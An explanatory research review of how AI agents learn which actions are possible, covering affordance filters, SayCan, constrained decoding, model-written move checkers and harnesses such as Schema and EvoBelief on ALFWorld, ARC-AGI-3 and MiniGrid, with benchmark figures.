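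Models can learn from some of these failures if they can still see what happened earlier. In the RoboColiseum tests, Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts with its full harness, but in only two when the researchers removed the record of earlier actions. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed placement, 华尔街见闻 reports. Berman and colleagues found that on simple control problems, newer Claude models generally did no better than older ones on the first attempt but improved more on later ones. The learning was narrow, however. Practice helped models plan a route through a short L-shaped hallway, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs.

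Models' good judgement in text also transfers poorly to controlling a robot from camera images. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. The robot went wrong at recognising the knife, a step that a model can skip when a text description labels the object. GroundAct's text scenes let agents skip the same step.

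## How can an agent's choices be limited to actions that will work?

An agent can avoid impossible actions without knowing they are impossible if its harness removes them from the options or blocks them before they reach the environment. This doesn't change the model's expectations about which actions will work. The information about what works is in a separate filter, which somebody has to write or train.

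### Filters for text games

Ordinary text reflects which verbs fit which objects. For example, people throw and drop rocks but don't impeach them. Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017) used this pattern in *What can you do with a rock?* to choose verbs for an agent playing text games. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm derives from the contexts in which the word appears on Wikipedia. Arithmetic on these vectors can complete analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

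To find the verb that goes with "sword" in the way that "sing" goes with "song", they averaged the difference between verb and noun over 15 familiar pairs, including "drink water" and "open door":

a = (1/m) Σ (vᵢ − nᵢ)

Here vᵢ and nᵢ are the vectors for the verb and noun in pair i, and m is the number of pairs. Adding a to the vector for "sword" gives a point whose nearest verbs include "unsheathe", "wield" and "duel". Adding it to the vector for "apple" leads to "install" and "reboot", because Wikipedia mostly uses the word for the company.

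The filter cut a list of 1,000 verbs to 30 in each state, and the agent also kept navigation commands and six generally useful verbs such as "get" and "open". Agents with affordance filters scored points in 16 of 50 games, compared with 12 for an agent without them. Filters based on a common-sense database or on how often words occur together did worse because they often removed the verbs that earned points. All of these filters are priors, so they keep "open" as an option for a door even if it is nailed shut.

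A game's error messages offer better evidence. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, trained one network to estimate the value of each action and another to predict whether the game would reject it. A rejection arrives immediately, whereas the points for a good action may come many moves later, so an agent can learn what to avoid sooner than what to do. The method removes action a in state s if

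e(s, a) − c(s, a) > ℓ

where e is the predicted rejection signal, c is a margin of uncertainty that shrinks with experience, and ℓ is a threshold, set at 0.6 in the experiments. An action with a predicted signal of 0.9 stays available while the margin is 0.5 and disappears once the margin falls to 0.2.

Zahavy and colleagues proved that, with high probability, such a rule will never remove a valid action. The proof assumes that the rejection signal is a linear function of the state's features, which is only approximately true when a neural network produces those features. It also assumes that the best strategy never needs an action that the signal marks as invalid. In Zork, the agent's best scores averaged 39 out of 350 points when it chose from 131 actions taken from a guide to solving the game, but only 16 when it chose from a list of 1,227. The learned filter evidently did not make up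 for the less carefully chosen list.

*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), a paper on learning from forbidden actions, points out that filtering changes which actions are available to the agent but not the values it has learned for them. If the filter were turned off, the agent might well go back to actions that the game rejects.

In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used a language model to narrow the agent's choices. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on transcripts of people playing 590 text games, leaving out the 28 Jericho games they used for testing. At each step the trained model, CALM, proposed 30 commands, and a reinforcement learning agent learned which of them led to points. Without training on the transcripts, GPT-2 produced commands that the games could not parse.

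The agent with CALM averaged 9.4 per cent of the maximum score. An earlier agent that used handwritten rules averaged 5.6 per cent, and one of two agents that received Jericho's lists of admissible commands averaged 13.0 per cent. In eight games, the agent with CALM beat both agents that received the lists. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM leaves out admissible but pointless commands, such as "throw egg at sword", because people never type them.

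"Keep CALM and Explore" also tested whether CALM was leaving out important commands. If the agent had always matched the best run it found during training, its average score would have been 14.7 per cent, so much of its difficulty was in learning from good runs. But none of those runs could include a command that CALM never proposed, so the test can't measure how much the agent missed. Cutting the number of proposals from 30 to ten lowered the agent's actual average score to 5.6 per cent.

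### SayCan: useful and possible

A robot needs a filter that depends on what is in front of it. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built one for a wheeled robot with a single arm. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". It scores every skill by multiplying two estimates:

score = p(useful | instruction) × p(succeeds | current state)

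The first estimate is the probability that the language model assigns to each skill's description as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. The software reads off this probability instead of having the model write freely. The second estimate comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict reward from camera images. The reward is 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the expected reward is the probability of success.

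Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a probability of 0.3, so on its own it would choose to pick up the sponge. The value function estimates that picking up a sponge has a 0.1 probability of success, and finding one has a 0.9 probability. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for picking up the sponge and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for finding one, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once a sponge is in view, the estimated probability of picking it up successfully might rise to 0.9. If the language model still gives that action a probability of 0.6, its score is now 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

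SayCan never rules a skill out completely, so it can still choose one that will probably fail if the model scores the alternatives as useless. The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

The robot received 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. Human raters judged 84 per cent of its plans correct, and it completed 74 per cent of the instructions. In a real kitchen the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. These results are old, but the comparisons still show what the value functions contributed. The table gives the percentage of correct plans in the mock kitchen. The last column covers 11 instructions that the robot received at different stages of the task, for example with the can already in its hand.

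| Method | All instructions | Instructions that depend on the current state |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 84 | 64 |
| Language model chooses among the skills alone | 67 | 18 |
| Language model writes freely, software picks the nearest skill | 74 | 36 |

The value functions helped most where the right action depended on the current state, though this finding rests on only 11 instructions. Ahn and colleagues attributed 35 per cent of the system's errors to wrong affordance estimates from the value functions and 65 per cent to the language model, which often stopped too early on long tasks.

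SayCan adds each skill it chooses to the prompt, whether or not the skill worked. If the robot fails to pick up a sponge, the value function's scores may reflect that its hand is still empty, but the language model continues from a prompt that lists the sponge as picked up.

### Judging what an object allows from its picture

SayCan's estimates cover only the skills the robot has practised. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (Siva, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) introduces A4D, a filter that can be extended to new affordances. It applies vector arithmetic like that of Fulda and colleagues to images, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space.

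For an affordance such as "movable", A4D draws a line from the vector for its opposite, z₀, to the vector for the affordance, z₁. It then finds where the vector for the picture, z, falls along that line:

λ = (z − z₀) · (z₁ − z₀) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖²

The position λ is 0 at the affordance's opposite and 1 at the affordance. A4D classifies the object as movable if λ is above ½, and the researchers train the vectors on labelled images so that each image's λ falls on the correct side of ½.

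A4D was right 94 per cent of the time on kinds of object and affordances it had seen in training, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-5.4. It took 22 milliseconds per judgement, while GPT-5.4 took about 2.6 seconds. A4D's accuracy fell only to 86 per cent on new kinds of object, but it fell to about 60 per cent on new affordances, well below GPT-5.4's 83 to 85 per cent.

When A4D's existing affordances give uncertain results, it prompts a larger vision-language model to propose a new one and label some pictures. For example, when a robot was told to climb stairs and no existing affordance was suitable, the larger model added "traversable". In a separate test with correct labels, 16 examples raised accuracy on a new affordance from about 70 per cent to over 92 per cent. Larger updates reduced accuracy on the original affordances, which fell from 98.5 to 57.9 per cent after three rounds of training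 on all the new examples.

Siva and colleagues call this process affordance discovery, but the robot doesn't try any actions. Another model looks at a picture and judges whether the object would support the action, so the process adds to what the robot assumes before it acts. The researchers acknowledge that the affordance lines stay fixed after training, so if a cart that looks movable has locked wheels, a failed push doesn't change A4D's judgement. They demonstrated planning but did not evaluate it systematically.

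### From free text to a valid call

With software agents, the usual problem is instead that the model describes a sensible action in words the environment doesn't accept. One remedy is to replace the model's text with the most similar action the environment does accept. In the SayCan comparison, the software found that action by comparing sentence vectors.

Similarly worded actions can have different meanings. In the kitchen example from the beginning of the report, suppose the model writes "take bowl" while the cupboard is still closed. "Take plain bowl" is not yet admissible, so the closest match is "take heirloom bowl", which the owner has forbidden. "Open" and "close" can also be confused because they occur in nearly identical contexts. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) reduces this risk in its harness for ALFWorld, the simulated house, by substituting a close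 match only if its verb is compatible with the original.

Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest. If a model gives "zest" a probability of 0.7, "open" 0.2 and "take" 0.1, and the interpreter has no verb "zest", the probabilities of "open" and "take" rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. The model then has to use one of two verbs that originally had low probabilities. A designer can avoid forcing a bad choice by including an option such as asking the user.

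A typed schema defines the required format for most tools. It lists each function with its arguments and their types, for example that a booking needs a flight number in text and a whole number of passengers. A call can match the schema and still be impossible. Xu and colleagues tested agents in a simulated telephone company, where a call to resume a customer's line can name a real function, customer and line. It should still be blocked if the line isn't suspended, a bill is overdue or the contract has expired. Similarly, an airline agent can write a correctly formatted request to cancel a flight that has already departed.

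A schema restricts the action space A, but the admissible actions A(s) depend on the current state. A harness must therefore look up or track the state to check preconditions. Even then, the check can go out of date, because another customer may buy the last seat before the booking goes through.

The harness built by Xu and colleagues also enforces company rules about what the agent is permitted to do. It blocks flight changes on the cheapest tickets and limits compensation payments. Its error messages therefore need to show whether a call broke one of these rules or could not have worked.

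### Searching only among possible actions

A filter can also save work when an agent plans ahead. Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together on a table. The planner used a language model as its world model. Given a description of the blocks and an action, the model predicted the next arrangement, and the planner searched sequences of these predictions for one that would earn a reward.

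In the unfiltered version, the planner considered every action. In the filtered version, a language model first listed the actions possible in the current state, and the planner received predictions for only those actions. The researchers call this a partial world model because it covers only part of what the robot could attempt. A third version used a program that listed the possible actions without error. The table shows averages over four runs with three blocks and a limit of four simulations per search.

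| Planner | Search score | Simulations needed | Language model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Filter by language model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Filter by program | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The language model filter made the search succeed, but only the perfect filter reduced the number of model calls, because the language model filter needs extra calls to produce its list. With seven blocks, the filtered planner still did better in the simulator, although its average reward of 0.21 varied by 0.62 between runs.

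The experiment assumes a known reward function and a robot that already has low-level routines for moving a block to a location, so the planner never has to work out how to grasp. The researchers also wrote the most important preconditions into the prompt, for example that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it. The results therefore show that knowing the affordances helps a planner, but not that the language model discovered them.

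### The cost of a missing action

The number of attempts a filter can save grows quickly with the length of the plan. Suppose a robot has 20 actions, five of them pass the filter, and only one sequence of six actions solves the task. Random search needs an average of 20⁶, or 64 million, attempts without the filter and 5⁶, or 15,625, with it. But if the filter wrongly removes one of the six actions, the search will never succeed.

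Khetarpal and colleagues propose giving the excluded actions a small total probability, ε. With ε = 0.1, each of the five actions that pass the filter has a probability of 0.9 ÷ 5 = 0.18, and each of the other 15 has 0.1 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.0067. If the filter is right, the search takes about 29,400 attempts, nearly twice as many as before. If the filter is wrong about one action, the search takes about 794,000 attempts, still only about 1/80 as many as without a filter. The paper also proves that an agent can adapt ε to each task with a penalty that grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

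The blocks experiment used the strict filter, so the benefit of this correction is theoretical so far. The correction also suits planning better than acting, because a failed attempt in a simulation does no damage. A robot that sometimes tried excluded actions in the real world would need a way to tell which were merely unlikely to work and which were dangerous or forbidden.

### Checkers that models write

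Writing a filter by hand for every environment takes a lot of work, but a model can now do much of it. In a 2025 chess competition between language models, illegal moves accounted for 78 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs to prevent such moves in 145 text-based games, including chess, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Some of these games display a list of available moves, which the researchers removed.

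For each game, the model writes one function that proposes a legal move and another that checks whether a move is legal. The software plays the proposed moves in the real game until one fails, then returns up to five failures with their error messages for the model to correct. It repeats this, keeping several versions of the code and choosing which to refine. Training took an average of 14.5 rounds, though chess took 64. During play, Gemini chooses a move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, Gemini gets a warning and tries again.

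In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checkers won 56.3 per cent of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2 per cent. In 16 one-player games, Flash's average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, while Pro averaged 0.707. These models are old now, but the method doesn't depend on them.

The paper's abstract claims that the checkers prevent all illegal moves. They scored 100 per cent in their own tests, but in live one-player games the share of legal moves ranged from 96.6 to 100 per cent. With the checkers, it rose from 68 to 98 per cent in Peg Jump and from 85 to 97 per cent in the Fifteen Puzzle. Live scores were probably lower because the tests used moves that the code proposed. In live play, Gemini proposes the moves, and it makes some mistakes that the code never makes and never learned to catch.

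A legal-move rate also doesn't measure whether a checker blocks good moves, since a checker that permitted only one safe move would have a perfect rate. During training, the model revises the legality function when the function accepts a move that the game rejects. Lou and colleagues describe no correction for the opposite error, in which the function rejects a move that the game would have allowed.

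The checker's only inputs are the current game text and the proposed move, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier events, such as the ban on castling after the king has moved, unless the text records those events. Each game also needs its own checker, although an agent could in principle write one whenever it enters a new environment that tolerates mistakes. This process is a form of affordance discovery because the system learns from rejected moves what the game allows, but the knowledge is stored in the checker's code.

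### Whose knowledge a filtered score reflects

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the harness for Qwen3-4B, a small, weaker model. GPT-5.5 read transcripts of Qwen3-4B failing at training tasks and wrote code to prevent the failures. The software kept a change only if it improved the success rate on the training tasks. The researchers then froze the harness and tested it on new tasks in the same environments.

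A harness raised Qwen3-4B's success rate in ALFWorld from 16.5 to 88.1 per cent without any change to the model. Checking actions contributed little to this gain. Removing the part of the harness that validates and corrects commands lowered accuracy by only 1 per cent in relative terms, while removing the part that responds to feedback lowered it by 86.5 per cent. The feedback part does much more than narrow the options, since it tracks what the agent is holding and where it has been, interrupts loops and suggests the next step. In the airline tasks, however, removing the validation of actions caused a relative fall of 61.7 per cent, though the test set had only 20 tasks.

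Stronger models gained much less from the same harnesses. Across seven environments, average accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ALFWorld, all three already succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time without a harness. With harnesses, Qwen3-4B scored 88 per cent there and GPT-5.5 scored 95, so the harnessed scores alone make the two models' knowledge of the simulated house look about equal.

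Lou and colleagues made this separation complete by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write code that plays the one-player games without consulting a language model. The code averaged a reward of 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. An evaluation meant to measure a model's own knowledge therefore needs to report results without the filter too, or at least count the actions that the filter blocked or changed.

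A filter that blocks actions before they run also stops the agent from finding out when the filter is wrong. If the airline began to allow changes to its cheapest tickets, the harness would keep rejecting those changes, and no call would reach the booking system to show that they now work.

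## Can a frozen model learn an environment's rules while acting in it?

Some harnesses, unlike the airline harness, store rules that the agent finds while acting and revise them when the environment contradicts them. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change.

### From notes and skills to testable rules

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of storage to two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, a model wrote a reflection on the feedback from an attempt, and the software kept the reflection for later attempts. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, stored working programs in a skill library and reused them in new tasks. Neither system is current, but agents still keep notes and skill files.

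Notes and skills mostly record how to act and leave out rules about the environment, as *EvoBelief* illustrates with a constructed example. An agent believes that a compound is stable up to 120 °C, heats it to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed. A note to use a lower temperature would fix only that procedure. If the agent instead recorded that the compound decomposes at 100 °C, it could also work out how to store and ship the compound and which methods of analysis are too hot.

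A rule of this kind makes a prediction, so software can test it. Program induction, the search for a program that reproduces a set of examples, can produce such rules. Given the examples abc → cba and cab → bac, the search might find a program that reverses its input. In an environment, every action supplies a new example. The input is the situation and the action, and the output is what happened next.

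WorldCoder, a 2024 system, had a language model write programs that predicted an environment's behaviour. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) point out in *OPINE-World* that WorldCoder needed a ready-made description of the objects in the scene. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 sees only coloured cells, so it has to work out what the objects are as well as what they do.

### Schema: write the rules, replay the past, plan, and check each step

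Schema, which Zeng and colleagues released in September 2026, gives the model a permanent workspace and tools for four operations. The model decides when to use each one.

- **Write.** The model writes its current understanding as a program P. Given the program's memory zₜ, the observation oₜ and an action aₜ, the program predicts the next observation and updates its memory: (ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ).
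- **Replay.** The harness runs the program on every past action and lists each case where the prediction differs from what happened. The program passes only if the list is empty.
- **Plan.** The harness searches for a sequence of actions inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game. The target can be the goal or a situation in which the model could test an uncertain rule.
- **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it discards the rest of the plan and returns the surprise to the model.

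In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The replay then matched 138 of 139 past actions. After the model added a rule to the program for whatever had changed the colour, the replay matched all 139. The harness found a 15-step solution by examining 795 distinct simulated states.

A game from DiG-bench shows how the model revises a rule. The agent has to find out which strings of the letters a to d satisfy a hidden condition, and it can ask about any string before taking a quiz. The game accepted "a", so the agent guessed that valid strings end in "a". The game then rejected "ba", and the agent changed the rule to strings that both start and end in "a". When the game accepted "ac", which contradicted that rule, the agent proposed that a valid string has more a's than b's. It tested this on "baa", "abba" and "cad", and all three results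 fit the rule. It then answered all eight quiz questions correctly, after 12 queries.

The rule that strings end in "a" also fit all the evidence when the agent first wrote it down. A successful replay shows only that a program matches what the agent has already tried, so the agent still has to choose new tests that the program might fail.

### What each part of Schema contributes

The table compares Schema with ordinary coding harnesses (Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT) on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Scores are percentages and reward both finishing levels and using few actions.

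| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 | 22 |

With Fable 5, Schema used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline. The games came out in March 2026, after the models' training data ends, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions. But these are the easier, public games, which anyone designing a harness can study.

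Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9 |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3 |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2 |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No step-by-step check while acting | 52.4 |

The check during action matters most in this table. In one level, the agent without this check assumed that it could use a refuelling station more than once, and committed to a 43-action plan that depended on this. The station vanished as the agent left it on the first action, but the agent still carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, the agent without the check took 58 per cent of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

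The replay protects old knowledge. In another game, the version without replay changed its program to fix a problem on the current level, and the program's agreement with past observations fell from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. Complicated geometry is hard to work out in prose. On a level where the agent had to fit pieces together while one of them grew, the prose version took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the program version.

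The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the main evaluation, the full system averaged 84.8 per cent on the same ten games with the same model, about 12 points more than in this experiment. The limit of 2,000 actions per game or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference. Every removal lowered the score, but the drops ranged only from 11 to 21 points, so the ranking of the parts may not be reliable.

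Programs also helped in MazeBench, a much longer game set in a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, GPT-6 Astra had collected 30 gems in Schema and 23 in Codex. Early in the run, it learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until it hits an obstacle or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the conversation more than 20 times, Astra used the same code for sliding to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct. Astra finished with 33 gems in Schema, above the median of 29 for the top 50 human players, though the best of them had 80.

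### Why Schema helped on DiG-bench when other software did not

Battleday and colleagues found that agent software such as Prime Agent did not help Claude Opus 5 on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench, while Zeng and colleagues report that Schema helped GPT-6 Astra. The two studies differ in design, model and games, and together these differences account for most of the apparent conflict.

Prime Agent lets a model revise its own prompts, notes and skills. Schema goes further by requiring the model to turn its beliefs about the game into predictions and check them. A model with a notebook and a code interpreter could do the same on its own, but it isn't required to.

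Astra is also a much stronger player than Opus 5. Battleday and colleagues tested Opus 5 on all 20 games in the two hardest tiers, and it won 8 in the basic harness. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on the 21 public games, only 6 of which are in those tiers. At maximum effort, Astra won 4 of those 6 without Schema and all 6 with it.

Schema helped Astra less when Astra reasoned more. Over three runs at medium effort, Astra won an average of 8.7 of the 21 games in the basic harness and 19.3 in Schema. At maximum effort, the averages were 18.0 and 20.3. Much of Schema's benefit here therefore seems to come from careful testing that Astra can also do without Schema, given enough reasoning.

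Zeng and colleagues compared Schema only with the basic harness on these games, so part of the gain may come simply from being able to run code. To separate the causes, someone would have to run both Opus 5 in Schema and Astra in an ordinary coding harness on the 20 hardest games.

### Choosing what to test next

Schema leaves the choice of experiments to the model, while OPINE-World gives it some guidance. Both have the model write a program and correct it after failed predictions, but OPINE-World also records unproven ideas in ordinary language and keeps a count of what each action has done to each type of object.

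Suppose the agent has clicked green squares n times in a certain context, and the most common result occurred k times. OPINE-World gives further tests of that click the priority

1 − k / (1 + n)

After one click, the priority is 0.5. After six clicks with the same result, it falls to 0.14, but if three of the six changed the square's colour and three did nothing, it is 0.57. Because the games are deterministic, mixed results mean that the agent has overlooked something relevant, so the harness also prompts the model to look for the missing distinction.

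With Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and finished 20 of the 25. Without the counts, it scored 58.2 per cent and finished 12. In two of the games where performance fell most, this version repeated similar action sequences and left other interactions untested. Choosing actions at random did not fix this.

Courtis and colleagues report that the model scored 1.5 per cent without their system. That equals ARC Prize's published score for Opus 4.8 on the semi-private games, so it may come from a different set of games than the one used to test their system. Opus 4.8's score of 45.4 per cent in Claude Code is a more useful comparison, because that harness also let the model write and run code.

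### EvoBelief: evidence before a rule may guide action

Schema can plan with a program as soon as the model has written it. EvoBelief, from October 2026, is more cautious. It stores each piece of knowledge as a hypothesis of the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, then result Y will follow. The system starts with no hypotheses. It forms one when a prediction fails, or when the agent's next decision depends on something it doesn't know.

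A new hypothesis can justify an experiment but cannot yet guide the agent's work. Before the system can reuse it across tasks, the hypothesis needs support from at least two different objects in at least two separate episodes. At least one of those observations must be independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced. The event that first suggested the hypothesis is never enough by itself. If counterexamples appear, the system narrows the rule to the cases the evidence still supports. It suspends a rule that no longer has enough support, and retires a rule that has no support left after repeated counterexamples.

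In one ALFWorld task, an agent relying on its prior had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. It was holding the mug at a counter, across the kitchen from the fridge. It predicted that "cool mug 3 with fridge 1" would work, tried it from there and read "Nothing happens". It still hadn't completed the task when the run ended at the limit of 50 decisions.

Five tasks earlier, while cooling bread, EvoBelief had formed the rule that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. It had confirmed the rule two tasks later with lettuce. For the mug, it therefore predicted that the command would have no effect, sent the agent to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions.

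Adding EvoBelief's learned rules to an otherwise identical agent raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on 134 ALFWorld tasks from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 44.8 to 76.1 per cent. One of the rules was that the agent needs an empty hand to pick something up. Even the best agents in TALES failed to infer this, but they started each game afresh, whereas EvoBelief carried its rules from task to task.

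Records of earlier episodes can partly serve the same purpose. When every agent also received relevant observations from past tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time with EvoBelief and 72.4 per cent with WorldEvolver, a rival system that stores past events and facts. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### A matching key that never works

*EvoBelief* also tested rules that contradict a model's expectations, using a small gridworld called MiniGrid. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes. After that, only the green key works, and the agent isn't told about the change.

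Two families of tasks add another odd rule. The table shows the percentage of episodes solved before and after the switch of keys.

| Task family | Additional rule | Prior-driven agent | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG-C | the box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0, then 0 | 61.7, then 95.0 |
| MG-M | the key only unlocks the door, and a second toggle with empty hands opens it | 1.7, then 0 | 78.3, then 81.7 |
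| MG-R | none | 48.3, then 50.0 | 83.3, then 78.3 |

The model could often find the working key after trying the false one. In one MG-C episode, a simpler agent without learned rules tried the red key three times, then tried the others and opened the door with the blue one. It then tried three times to lift the box but never closed the door behind it. Few people would think to close the door either, and the agent had only 24 steps in which to guess.

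The results for MG-C and MG-M come from layouts that the researchers used while developing the system. On new layouts for these families, EvoBelief solved 69.6 per cent of episodes and the prior-driven agent solved 1.3 per cent. When the researchers also renamed every colour and room, the figures were 80.8 and 7.1 per cent. EvoBelief therefore does not depend on particular names, but a consistent renaming would still leave the decoy key matching the door, so the test does not remove the misleading expectation.

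All of the MiniGrid results use Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind current ones. A stronger model might try stranger ideas unaided. The prior-driven agent also kept no information between episodes, a severe disadvantage when the same odd rules applied for 20 episodes in a row. WorldEvolver did keep information, but it solved no MG-C episodes and at most 16.7 per cent of those in MG-M, so memory alone was not enough.

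In one recorded run, EvoBelief replaced an outdated rule. The agent followed the blue-key rule up to episode 20, but the rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. EvoBelief then stopped relying on the old evidence and began experimenting again. The agent succeeded in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed the green-key rule in episode 26.

Without deliberate experiments, the agent's success rate fell to 0.4 per cent. A version that learned rules but never acted on them still solved 57.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full system on the same layouts. Much of the benefit therefore came from the experiments themselves, which often took the agent most of the way to the box. Letting the agent act on a rule after a single observation made almost no difference, with 68.3 per cent of episodes solved. Requiring independent evidence, though sensible, showed no clear benefit here,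 probably because one observation is enough when the environment always responds in the same way.

### Whether the model or the harness did the learning

In ALFWorld and MiniGrid, EvoBelief gets its rules from code that compares the situation before and after each action. The harness never shows these rules to the language model that chooses actions, or tells it when a rule overrides its choice. Haiku 4.5 would make the same mistake with the mug in another harness, because EvoBelief learned how to cool a mug without changing the model.

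Schema divides the work differently. The model invents the objects and rules, designs the experiments and corrects the program, while the harness handles memory, search and checking. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) compared a general agent built on Codex with one designed for ARC-AGI-3 and found that stronger models can supply more of this structure themselves. The specialised agent organised observations by level, kept a written description of the game and let a script decide when to restart, but it had no extra information about any game's rules.

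The table gives average percentage scores on the 25 public games. The middle column shows results for the general agent with one instruction changed to tell it to stop and report when unsure. No human read the reports, and a script told the agent to continue and reminded it of the goal.

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With stop-and-report | ARC-specific agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 53.2 |
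| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

The specialised agent led the general one by 26 points in the weakest configuration and by 8 in the strongest. It also used nearly seven times as much computation in the weakest configuration and 1.7 times as much in the strongest, so better organisation may not explain the whole lead.

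Writing rules as programs may help strong models much less than the comparison in *Schema* suggests. Schema scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than the 62.3 per cent that Zeng and colleagues measured for Sol in Codex. But Rodionov's general agent, which is also a coding harness, scored 89.6 per cent on the public games with Sol at maximum effort, only 7 points less than Schema. Rodionov supplied each frame as both text and an image, explained how levels and restarts work, and had a script prompt the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Any of these could explain why this agent scored higher than Codex.

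A model can also try to write its own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026) had models build a harness for ARC-AGI-3, watch it play five games and revise it twice. They did this 27 times, with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and tested every version on 20 other public games. After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the others. The 95 per cent interval for the gain on the other games runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average effect there could be zero.

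Individual results varied widely, and one pair of revisions cut a harness's score on the other games from 44.0 to 22.0 per cent. The models could have kept the earlier version whenever a revision was no better, but they never did. Choosing whichever version had scored best on the practice games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points, although Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results. Schema guards against harmful revisions within a game by replaying the whole history after each change to the program.

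GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, needed little help. It came close to 100 per cent with ARC Prize's simple adapter and scored between 92.6 and 97.6 per cent with harnesses it built itself. Elaborate scaffolds have so far been most useful for models that do not reliably remember and test their own conclusions.

### Practice at a complex board game

Most of these methods learn rules that a short program can express. In Epoch AI's July 2026 tests, models barely improved at the board game Earthborne Rangers, which also requires strategy.

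The models had 10 or 30 playthroughs and could take notes, but they made poor use of their practice. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck of cards, and a strong deck can score twice as many points as a weak one. The basic choices allow 32 types of deck, but the models tried very few. They also kept taking avoidable "fatigue", which uses up cards and shortens each day of play. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models did not do significantly better in a few informal trials in Claude Code and Codex, or with code execution enabled.

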